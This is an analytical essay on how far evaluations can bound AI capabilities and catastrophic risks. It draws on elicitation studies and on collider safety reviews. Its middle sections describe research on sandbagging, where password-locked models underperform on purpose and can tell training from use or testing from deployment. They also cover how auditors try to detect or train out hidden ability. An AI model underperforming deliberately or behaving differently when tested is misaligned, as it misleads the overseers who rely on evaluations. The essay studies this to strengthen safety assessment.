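METR got a different result with Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares Claude Code with a very simple scaffold in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It compares them by the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as expected if the two were equally good. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did not significantly change GPT-5's time horizon either. Raising Opus 4.5's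 limit in Claude Code from 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 32 million barely changed the result.

The most likely explanation is that the gain depends on the scaffold the testers start with. METR's simple scaffold already suited Opus 4.5, unlike the standard CORE-Bench scaffold. If several well-made scaffolds give the same score, testers have some reason to think that another of the same kind will not raise the score much, but the 42% alone gave them no such reason.

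*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before the tests, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, more than the scores of two smaller Claude models, while GPT-5.5's, from OpenAI, varied by only 6. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Opus's lowest-scoring scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may account for part of the difference.

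Testers also have to decide how long a model may work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. They let the models submit many answers and counted the best one. The average gains from the larger budgets were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
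|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is better evidence of a limit, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. Yet even there, the share of answers above a set standard rose by 14 points between a model's first submission and its best, so a model that has stopped improving with one kind of extra effort can still improve with another.

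The cybersecurity results cast more doubt on inability judgments. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test that Goemans and colleagues use in their safety case template. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

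Experts who rely on published studies also face what *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls the publication elicitation gap. A paper may report what an older model did with a basic prompt, and readers may take this as what AI can do. According to Starace, an audit of 4,766 papers found that the typical study used AI that was already well behind the best available at the time of testing.

### Models that hide what they can do

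All these gains came from models that presumably were not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model might sandbag because low scores would bring fewer restrictions, or because someone trained it to. The AI Security Institute has found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This finding does not show that models sandbag unprompted.

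To study hidden capabilities, researchers train a model to do badly on a task unless its instructions contain a password. They measure the model's real ability with the password, then see whether testers can bring out that ability without it.

In early experiments reported in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training a model on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover its hidden capabilities, even when the examples covered only part of the subject. Researchers without examples could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers they judge to be better. This also often worked, but less reliably.

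Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, the testers had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, they classified only two of the five correctly.

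The testers did much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying the models that had them. Training on a single correct example of a task brought one sandbagging model above the level it reached with its password. The other model hid its ability on only one test, which required tools, and the testers ran out of time to train it on that test. When the researchers did that training after the contest, the model's score rose by about 35 points.

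This result supports inability judgments, because a tester does not need to know whether a model was sandbagging to find out what it can do. If the model still fails after training on correct examples of the task, deliberate underperformance becomes a less likely explanation. The result also supports Clymer and colleagues' reliance on this kind of training.

But recovery failed when the training did not match the task closely enough. Training on other tasks did not reveal what the second model was hiding, and training both models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing. For some dangerous capabilities, nobody can supply a matching example. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that a model might discover a kind of security flaw unknown to humans. "We can't train on examples we don't have," they wrote.

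Later work suggests that the examples need not be very good. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, researchers used weaker AI models to supply examples and judge answers in mathematics, science and programming. They trained the sandbagging model on the examples and then used reinforcement learning. The two steps together recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models...* Reinforcement learning alone usually failed because the model learned to give wrong answers that persuaded the weaker judge. Training on examples alone recovered only 40% of full performance in mathematics when the weakest model supplied the examples.

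The method became much less reliable when the model could distinguish training from normal use. With the weakest supervisor, the share of ability recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A tester who relies on this kind of training therefore needs evidence that the model cannot distinguish the two.

All these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to draw out the full abilities of these models than those of a model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it. Their two sandbagging models also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear correct answers. The experiments show that further training can defeat some sandbagging, but not how often it would work on a model that learned to sandbag unintentionally.

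Training can also raise the scores of honest models. One in the contest gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on one example. The second sandbagging model gained 35 points from training but only 13 from being given its password, so training did more than remove the sandbagging. It may have taught the model something new or brought out an ability that the password had not. Either way, someone able to train the model could have obtained the higher performance.

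### Whether anyone has fully elicited a recent model

Some people in AI safety think that nobody has drawn out everything a leading model can do since about 2018. That year Google released BERT, a language model that thousands of researchers spent years adapting to different tasks. Developers now replace their best models every few months, and researchers move on long before they have found everything the old one can do. On this view, nobody could refute the claim that a current model would automate nearly all AI research if a strong team spent four years drawing out its capabilities.

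The measurements do suggest that testing often stops too early. An existing tool added 36 points to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, and models were still improving on cybersecurity exercises after 50 million tokens. Researchers may also have entire methods of drawing out capabilities left to discover, since models trained to reason at length before answering became public only in late 2024.

A model that nobody has fully elicited might gain 1 point from better elicitation, or 50. METR found that a more elaborate scaffold and a larger budget added almost nothing, and McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets added little on three of the five benchmarks they studied. These results cover only the methods tried, so they don't rule out a large gain from a new one, but they make it unreasonable to assume that every low score greatly understates what the model can do.

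The comparison with BERT also weakens the argument. Nobody can measure the maximum ability of BERT or of a newer model. The case that researchers fully elicited BERT's ability rests on how many of them searched, for how long, and the fact that they eventually stopped finding much. The conclusion that BERT can do little more is therefore an inability judgment based on a failed search. Anyone who accepts it accepts that enough searching can support an upper bound, and the remaining disagreement is about how much is enough.

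The claim about 2018 is therefore probably true of the effort researchers have put into each model, but we can infer little from it about how much capability they have missed.

### Testing harder than an attacker

Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests could in principle assess the danger of misuse, because the only capabilities that matter are those a human attacker could draw out. If skilled testers cannot use the model to cause harm, and attackers are worse than the testers at drawing out its capabilities, the attackers should fail too.

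Developers can give testers advantages over attackers who can reach the model only through the developer's website. Testers can use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and they can train it further on the dangerous task.

The testers' advantage over attackers depends on keeping the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and retrain it. If a developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, testers lose most of this advantage, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. They cite experts who thought in 2024 that a determined government could steal the weights of leading models.

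The strength of this objection also depends on the attacker. Testers can probably draw out more of a model's capabilities than amateurs can, but governments may have more money and expertise, and their abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart add that a sophisticated attacker may have little reason to spend heavily on this if the model is no better than its own staff, but more reason if the model exceeds human ability or can automate an attack on a large scale.

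Testers can make their claims more precise by matching the tests to the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues suggest using results at large token budgets to see what well-funded groups could achieve, and results at small budgets to see what people with fewer resources could. A developer might have good evidence that a lone amateur with $1,000 cannot use a model for an attack, but much weaker evidence that a government with $100 million cannot.

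Attackers have more time than testers, because they can keep trying after a model's release, while testers usually have to reach a verdict before it. On CORE-Bench, Carlini used a commercial product to get a much better result than the benchmark's developers, less than two weeks after they published theirs. A judgment that a model cannot help attackers therefore needs some allowance for better elicitation after release, as in Buhl and colleagues' sample case, or the model's developer has to keep testing it while people use it.

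Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 fell short of these conditions and were "extremely likely" to miss important threats or capabilities. Under their concession, though, an expert can still make a sound judgment about what a particular kind of attacker cannot do with a model, even if nobody can say what the model could do at its best.

### Why autonomous systems are harder to bound

Barnett and Thiergart do not extend this concession to AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. For misuse, testers have to draw out a model's abilities better than other people can. An autonomous system might use abilities that testers never found, so they have to draw out its abilities better than the system itself can. It might also have deliberately underperformed during the tests.

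A margin of safety may also give less protection against such a system. A model can learn from the material it processes during a task, without further training (in-context learning). Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills this way. This is a serious objection to judgments about systems close to a threshold, but a much weaker one to judgments about a model like GPT-2, which falls far short of every skill the task requires.

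Tests may also come too late. A developer can test a model for misuse before release and then keep it from the public. But a dangerous autonomous system could cause harm during training or internal use, before testing is finished.

It is less clear that present systems use their own abilities better than human testers can. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in the Naptime tests once someone told it to look for a flaw. In METR's runs with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes identified its solution as poor late in a task but submitted it instead of trying another approach. It also wasted most of a limited number of queries by not printing the results. GPT-5 sometimes offered further help to a user who did not exist. These models left some of their ability unused when working alone, and people could improve the results by changing the instructions or the scaffold.

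This gives testers an advantage over some existing systems, but it may not last. Barnett and Thiergart expect that future systems may rely less on scaffolds as developers train them to carry out long tasks, although they call this prediction very uncertain. In Starace's results, that reliance has not declined steadily so far. Testers who rely on this advantage should check whether the system can already write and improve its own scaffold, since it would then no longer need people to do so.

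## The objection that unknown mechanisms break upper bounds

An upper bound on a model's risk could be wrong even if testers found everything the model can do, because the harm could happen in a way that the safety argument leaves out. Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when some people feared that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. They responded with very small upper bounds on the risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far such bounds can be trusted when the arguments behind them may be flawed.

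### The bound and the argument behind it

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Readers need a probability that allows for a flaw, and a standard rule supplies it:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound. P(X | A) is the figure in the report, and P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

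In their example, the argument looks very solid, and a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The formula gives

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A better calculation within the same argument would not reduce that risk. If the report had given 1 in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible, the answer would still be about 1 in a million.

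Pessimistic inputs do not protect an upper bound from unknown mechanisms either. An engineer unsure of a bolt's strength can assume it is weak, but nobody can choose a pessimistic value for a process missing from the calculation.

The objection weakens very small bounds the most. If an expert puts a risk at 1 in 100 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, the risk rises only to about 1.1 in 100, even if a flaw would make the catastrophe certain. But with the same chance of a flaw, a developer aiming for Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year would also have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 if the safety case is wrong. In a young field, where perhaps one argument in ten has a serious flaw, even a bound of 1 in 100 would be in doubt. Bishop and colleagues' formula for conservative claims about software has a similar structure.

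The report in the example is still useful evidence. If the reader would have put the risk at 1 in 1,000 without any safety argument, the report justifies lowering that estimate to 1 in a million, but not to 1 in a billion.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often apparently good arguments are wrong, including how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are not retracted.

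People also get simple arithmetic wrong when mistakes have serious consequences. Hospital staff, whose errors can kill patients, get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of the cases studied. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

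Long arguments have more chances for error. One safety argument for a collider had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk it was meant to bound.

These figures support a P(not A) above 1 in 1,000 only if "flawed" includes mistakes of every size. A rounding error rarely reverses a paper's conclusion, so under that definition P(X | not A) should be very small. If "flawed" means that the argument no longer supports its conclusion, P(X | not A) is larger, but such flaws are rarer. Combining the frequency of small mistakes with the consequences of large ones therefore exaggerates the risk. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate, and their 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration.

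### Whether the argument proves too much

Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. If a tiny chance of error makes an activity unacceptable, then every activity seems unacceptable.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The two possibilities cancel out, so people can ignore both. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might do harm, and nobody has described a comparable danger in leaving it off.

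This reply is reasonable, but it relies on people who understand pencils being able to recognise that no plausible mechanism exists. Ord and colleagues therefore do not reject all such negative judgments, and their own argument has sensible limits only if some of these judgments are reliable.

They also consider the objection that a flaw could make the true risk lower than the report's figure. This is possible, but a figure of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Their own argument may also be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million, the combined figure is about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's.

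The practical remedy is to add arguments that do not share the same weaknesses. Two independent arguments, like the two protection systems at Sizewell B, are far less likely to both fail than a single argument is to fail. In practice, arguments are rarely fully independent, because the same experts often base them on the same theories.

### Three cases in which experts left something out

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. The longer the planet had been cooling, the less heat should remain. Kelvin got an answer of 20 to 40 million years. The accepted figure today is about 4.5 billion. According to Ord and colleagues, the calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

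Kelvin's figures are described as estimates, but his range also had an upper end of 40 million years, and the Earth's true age is more than 100 times greater. Multiplying every estimate by 100 protected the imaginary expert on failure rates, but it would raise Kelvin's upper end only to 4 billion years, which is still too low. A margin based on an expert's usual errors does not allow for a process that nobody knows about.

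Weapons designers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear laboratory, made a smaller error with the Castle Bravo bomb. They predicted that it would release the equivalent of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million when they tested it in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would play no part in the explosion, but Ord and colleagues say that it contributed most of the energy.

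The designers' range was a prediction of the yield, not a stated limit on it, so the case is weaker evidence against upper bounds than Kelvin's. The bomb released less than twice the top of the predicted range, so a bound of three times that figure would have held. But the designers left out the effect of lithium-7 even though they knew it was in the bomb, understood the relevant theory and had strong reasons to be careful.

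In the 1940s, scientists at the same laboratory had successfully handled another danger, that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere alight. They argued from established physical principles that a chain reaction in nitrogen would not sustain itself. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers their analysis a fairly definitive refutation. The scientists also noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended more work.

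Engineers did set an upper bound for accidents at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. Liquid helium cools the collider's magnets, and a leak into the underground tunnel could displace the air that workers breathe. An earlier risk analysis defined a maximum credible incident, the worst accident that the analysts thought plausible. On September 19, 2008, an electrical fault during tests caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow substantially exceeded the maximum credible incident.

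The analysis had left out a severe accident that involved no new physics, in a machine whose parts the engineers understood. The director general of CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, called the incident "unforeseen". The bound failed, but CERN said that the safety systems had worked as expected and that nobody had been at risk. Engineers then revised the accident scenario and changed the protective equipment.

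### Using nature's record instead of a model

The best reply to Ord and colleagues is that some bounds do not depend on knowing how a disaster would happen. If a kind of event has already happened many times without harm, the next one is unlikely to cause harm, whatever the mechanism.

Physicists use this reasoning to defend colliders. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, and some of these collisions release more energy than any in the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculate in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent of the LHC's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and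 about a billion times on the Sun, which has a much larger surface.

A safe record bounds the risk just as failure-free tests bound a software failure rate. If each collision has the same small probability q of causing a disaster, the chance that N collisions pass safely is about e^(−qN). If qN is 3, this chance is about 5%, so q is below 3/N with 95% confidence. The risk from a further n collisions is then at most about 3n/N. If 100,000 times as many collisions have occurred safely in nature as the planned experiment would produce, the bound is 3 in 100,000.

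This is a modest bound when the possible loss is the whole planet. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) derives a similar bound, about 1.7 in 100,000, from the Earth's survival alone, assuming a tenfold increase in the LHC's collision rate. The much smaller figures that physicists quote come from the survival of the Sun and other stars.

### What the first Brookhaven review excluded

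Physicists had used the same reasoning in 1999 for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which collides gold nuclei. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven's reviewers thought established physics ruled this out. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has plenty of iron on its surface. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have struck it for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

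Kent worked out that the evidence in the first version of the review implied a probability of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life below about 2 in 10 billion, 2 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions. The reviewers said that even the two weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody would find a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. With 6 billion people alive, it is equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths.

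In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the reviewers had gone wrong. Under their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's survival would then be almost impossible, which sounds very reassuring. But the expected number of strangelets falls in proportion to the risk at RHIC, and the Moon's chance of survival rises very quickly as that number falls:

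| Probability of disaster at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

On these assumptions, the Moon's survival is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be unacceptable. The Moon would often have survived even at that risk.

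Kent stresses that these figures are bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory predicts. But someone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Better calculations also made the bounds ten times stricter. Johnson (2016) recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that RHIC started up in 2000, and that Brookhaven later upgraded it and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. A bound based on nature's record covers a certain number of collisions of a certain kind, so it needs recalculating when the number or kind changes.

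### How closely nature has to match the experiment

A natural record needs no model of the disaster, but somebody still has to decide which natural events are similar enough to count. The revised review, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, shows how much depends on this choice. "Gold" in the table includes other very heavy nuclei:

| Collisions on the Moon that count as similar | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
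|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold with iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in a million |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | None |

The bound gets weaker as the match improves, because closer matches are rarer. Jaffe and colleagues trusted the strictest bound most, because they had theoretical reasons to expect fewer strangelets at higher energies and considered iron heavy enough to represent gold. These reasons may be good, but they are claims about how strangelets form, so this bound depends partly on a mechanism.

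The Moon could also have remained safe even if RHIC was dangerous, because the two kinds of collision can leave their products moving at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target like the Moon, whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast, so a strangelet would probably break apart as it moved through the Moon. In a collider like RHIC, two beams meet head-on and can leave something almost at rest, so a strangelet made there might survive.

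Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a natural event without this difference. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, where they could produce slow strangelets. These would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy some of those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, such strangelets must be very rare. This reasoning gave an upper bound of about 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

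Other physicists then found a gap in this argument too. If strangelets lasted long enough to do harm on Earth but decayed before reaching a star, the supernova record would not be evidence against them. Jaffe and colleagues considered the assumptions behind such gaps far-fetched, and wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions."

Someone can always invent another difference between nature's experiment and the new one, so an argument from nature cannot satisfy a critic who accepts every such difference as an objection. But the difference in speed followed from how colliders work, so the reviewers were right to examine it.

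Physicists used several arguments to address a similar problem at the LHC. Some theories allowed the collider to produce microscopic black holes, which Ellis and colleagues expected to decay almost at once. If the black holes were stable and charged, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both still exist. If they were stable and neutral, fast ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, while slow ones from the collider might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and astronomers still see these stars.

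Each argument covers a way in which the others might fail. Ord and colleagues recommend this remedy and praised its use here, but they did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They had seen no argument for a figure that low.

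The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it appears. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that if planets were often destroyed, anyone left to consider the question would live on a planet that had survived by luck, and would see a safe record however dangerous the universe was. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap in the argument. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

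This flaw supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook serious errors in important safety arguments. But the repaired argument gave a very low bound, so the flawed argument's conclusion was probably true. Distant white dwarfs avoid most of the difficulty, because people on Earth could have noticed if such stars were missing.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of cosmic rays

An upper bound can therefore hold even when the mechanism is unknown, if the same kind of event has already happened far more often than people plan to repeat it, under conditions at least as severe, and if any harm would have left visible traces. New AI systems do not meet these conditions well.

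Cosmic rays are useful evidence about a collider's safety because many of them exceed its energy. Earlier models have a long record of use, but they are usually less capable than the new one. This makes them more like the Moon's low-energy collisions, which are plentiful but relevant only if the difference in energy does not matter. Jaffe and colleagues had reasons to think that higher energy made strangelets less likely, whereas greater capability is usually what makes people worry about a new AI model.

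Humans are a better comparison for some dangers. If a model is roughly as skilled as a competent programmer, we can draw on society's long experience of what competent programmers do, including criminal ones. That experience is much less useful for judging thousands of copies of the model working together at high speed, or a model with an unusual combination of skills.

Once people are using a model, its own record becomes evidence, but this record is short compared with the use still to come. If a billion uses pass without a disaster, and future uses are similar, the 95% upper bound is 3 disasters per billion uses. A second billion uses could bring three disasters without contradicting that bound. Dar and colleagues made a mistake of this kind when they wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. As Kent noted, their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth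 during that time. The cosmic-ray argument avoids the problem because past natural collisions outnumber the planned ones by at least 100,000 to 1. No developer can use a model that many times more before release than people will use it afterwards.

The future uses may not be similar either. Protons collide in the same way whether or not anyone observes them, but a model may behave differently when it has new tools or detects that it isn't being tested.

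Developers can also set an upper bound without listing mechanisms, by limiting what is available to lose. The Castle Bravo designers could have assumed that every ingredient would release all the nuclear energy it contained, which would have included the lithium-7 whether or not they expected it to react. An AI agent with access to an account containing $500 cannot spend more than $500 from it, whatever plan it follows. This bound depends on the bank's controls working and covers only that account. The agent might still persuade someone to send it more money, or do harm that requires no money.

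## How likely experts are to notice a capability that exists

Developers can seldom limit the harm from a model the way a $500 balance limits spending, so most safety cases depend on an expert's judgment that the model cannot do a certain thing. People on both sides can accept that this judgment counts as evidence only if the expert would probably have judged otherwise if the model had the capability. They disagree about how often this is true of experts who are bad at predicting new systems.

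### What a negative finding does to the odds

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous task. An expert examines the model and concludes that it cannot. Assume for now that the expert detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the expert would miss 20 of them. The expert would also clear the 800 models without it. Of the 820 cleared models, 20 would have the capability, so the regulator's estimate falls from 20% to about 2.4%.

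If the detection probability is only 30%, the expert misses 140 of the 200. Then 140 of the 940 cleared models are dangerous, and the 20% falls only to about 15%. The general formula is

P(capability | expert says no) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the regulator's probability beforehand and d is the detection probability.

Skill at prediction does not appear in the formula. An engineer who is bad at guessing next year's test scores may still have a 90% chance of noticing a capability after spending weeks trying to get the model to use it. This supports the view that experts' judgments of a model's limits can count as evidence even if the experts predict badly. The opposing argument is that someone has to estimate d, the chance of noticing a capability that exists, and an expert who doesn't know what a model can do may not know how much the tests would miss either. If the regulator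 believes that d is 90% when it is 30%, the remaining risk is about six times what the regulator thinks. Researchers can measure d directly only for capabilities they have planted themselves, as in the experiments with password-locked models.

Experts do raise false alarms, but this weakens their negative findings less than one might expect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and an anxious expert detects 90% of real capabilities but also "finds" the capability in half of the harmless models. This expert clears 400 harmless models and 20 dangerous ones, so a clearance lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 4.8%. If a habitual sceptic never raises a false alarm but notices only 5% of real capabilities, a clearance lowers that probability only to about 19%. The sceptic may well be right more often overall, since most of the models are harmless, but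 the anxious expert's clearance is much stronger evidence that a model is harmless.

### When every expert misses the same thing

If experts make their mistakes independently, asking more of them is a good way for a regulator to make up for a low detection probability. But suppose that, if the capability exists, there is a 10% chance that a single cause makes every expert miss it. Otherwise, each expert independently has a 70% chance of finding it, so each one's overall detection probability is 63%. The table starts from the same 20% and compares these experts with others who also have a 63% detection probability but make their mistakes independently.

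| Experts who all say "it cannot" | Remaining probability, with the shared cause | Remaining probability, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.001% |

With the shared cause, no number of agreeing experts can bring the risk below about 2.4%, the same level a single expert with a 90% detection probability would reach. Someone who treats these experts as independent will be far too confident, because ten unanimous experts would seem to leave a risk of about 1 in 80,000 when it is about 1 in 40.

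The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies the sea with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Any number of scientists using the same net would reach the same conclusion. Experts who test an AI model with the same scaffold, or with the same incomplete instructions, might likewise all miss the same capability. Anyone who had run Gemini 1.5 Flash with the original Naptime instructions would have underestimated it in the same way. The staff Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 all worked at one company, so they may have overlooked some of the same things.

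Adding an expert helps much more if they would miss a capability for different reasons than the existing experts. Suppose the first group relies on prompting, and a second group retrains the model on the dangerous task. If the second group has an independent 10% chance of missing the capability, a negative finding from both groups lowers the risk to about 0.25%. But a model that can detect when it is being tested might fool both groups, which would again be a shared cause of error.

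### Absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He uses the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If finding something would count in favour of a hypothesis, failing to find it must count against that hypothesis, at least a little.

Sober's main example concerns fossils that are intermediate between two living species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if the species had a common ancestor and a 0.01% chance of finding something that looks like one if they did not. Finding one would multiply the odds of a common ancestor by 100. A failed search would divide them by only about 1.01, because the search would probably have failed either way.

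The same rule applies to the failed AI tests that Barnett and Thiergart discount. A failure divides the odds that the AI has the capability by 10 if the test had a 90% chance of detecting it, but only by 1.4 if that chance was 30%.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a stricter requirement. She holds that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the error had the claim been false. A test that detects a capability 30% of the time fails this requirement, since a dangerous model would pass as harmless 70% of the time. If such a test finds nothing, Sober would call the result weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, while Mayo would say that nobody has properly tested the claim yet.

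The two accounts lead to different reports when the capability seemed unlikely from the start. If a developer puts the chance at 1% and runs the 30% test, a negative result lowers it to 0.7%. The developer may be right to feel confident, but had nearly all of that confidence before the test. A decision about release should use the 0.7% figure, which includes the prior belief. A safety case that cites the test as its evidence should meet Mayo's standard, or readers will credit the test with confidence that came from the prior belief.

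Mayo's requirement also applies to each claim separately. The same set of failures can be a demanding test of the claim "the model cannot do this with our tools in 16 steps" but barely test the broader claim "the model cannot do this". The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found the same kind of gap between what the model did on the company's own tasks and what it might do in deployment.

Some sciences could not work if absence of evidence counted only when researchers strongly expected to find some. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that researchers who study the distant past use missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. Brewer argues that they do this because it helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what they should find.

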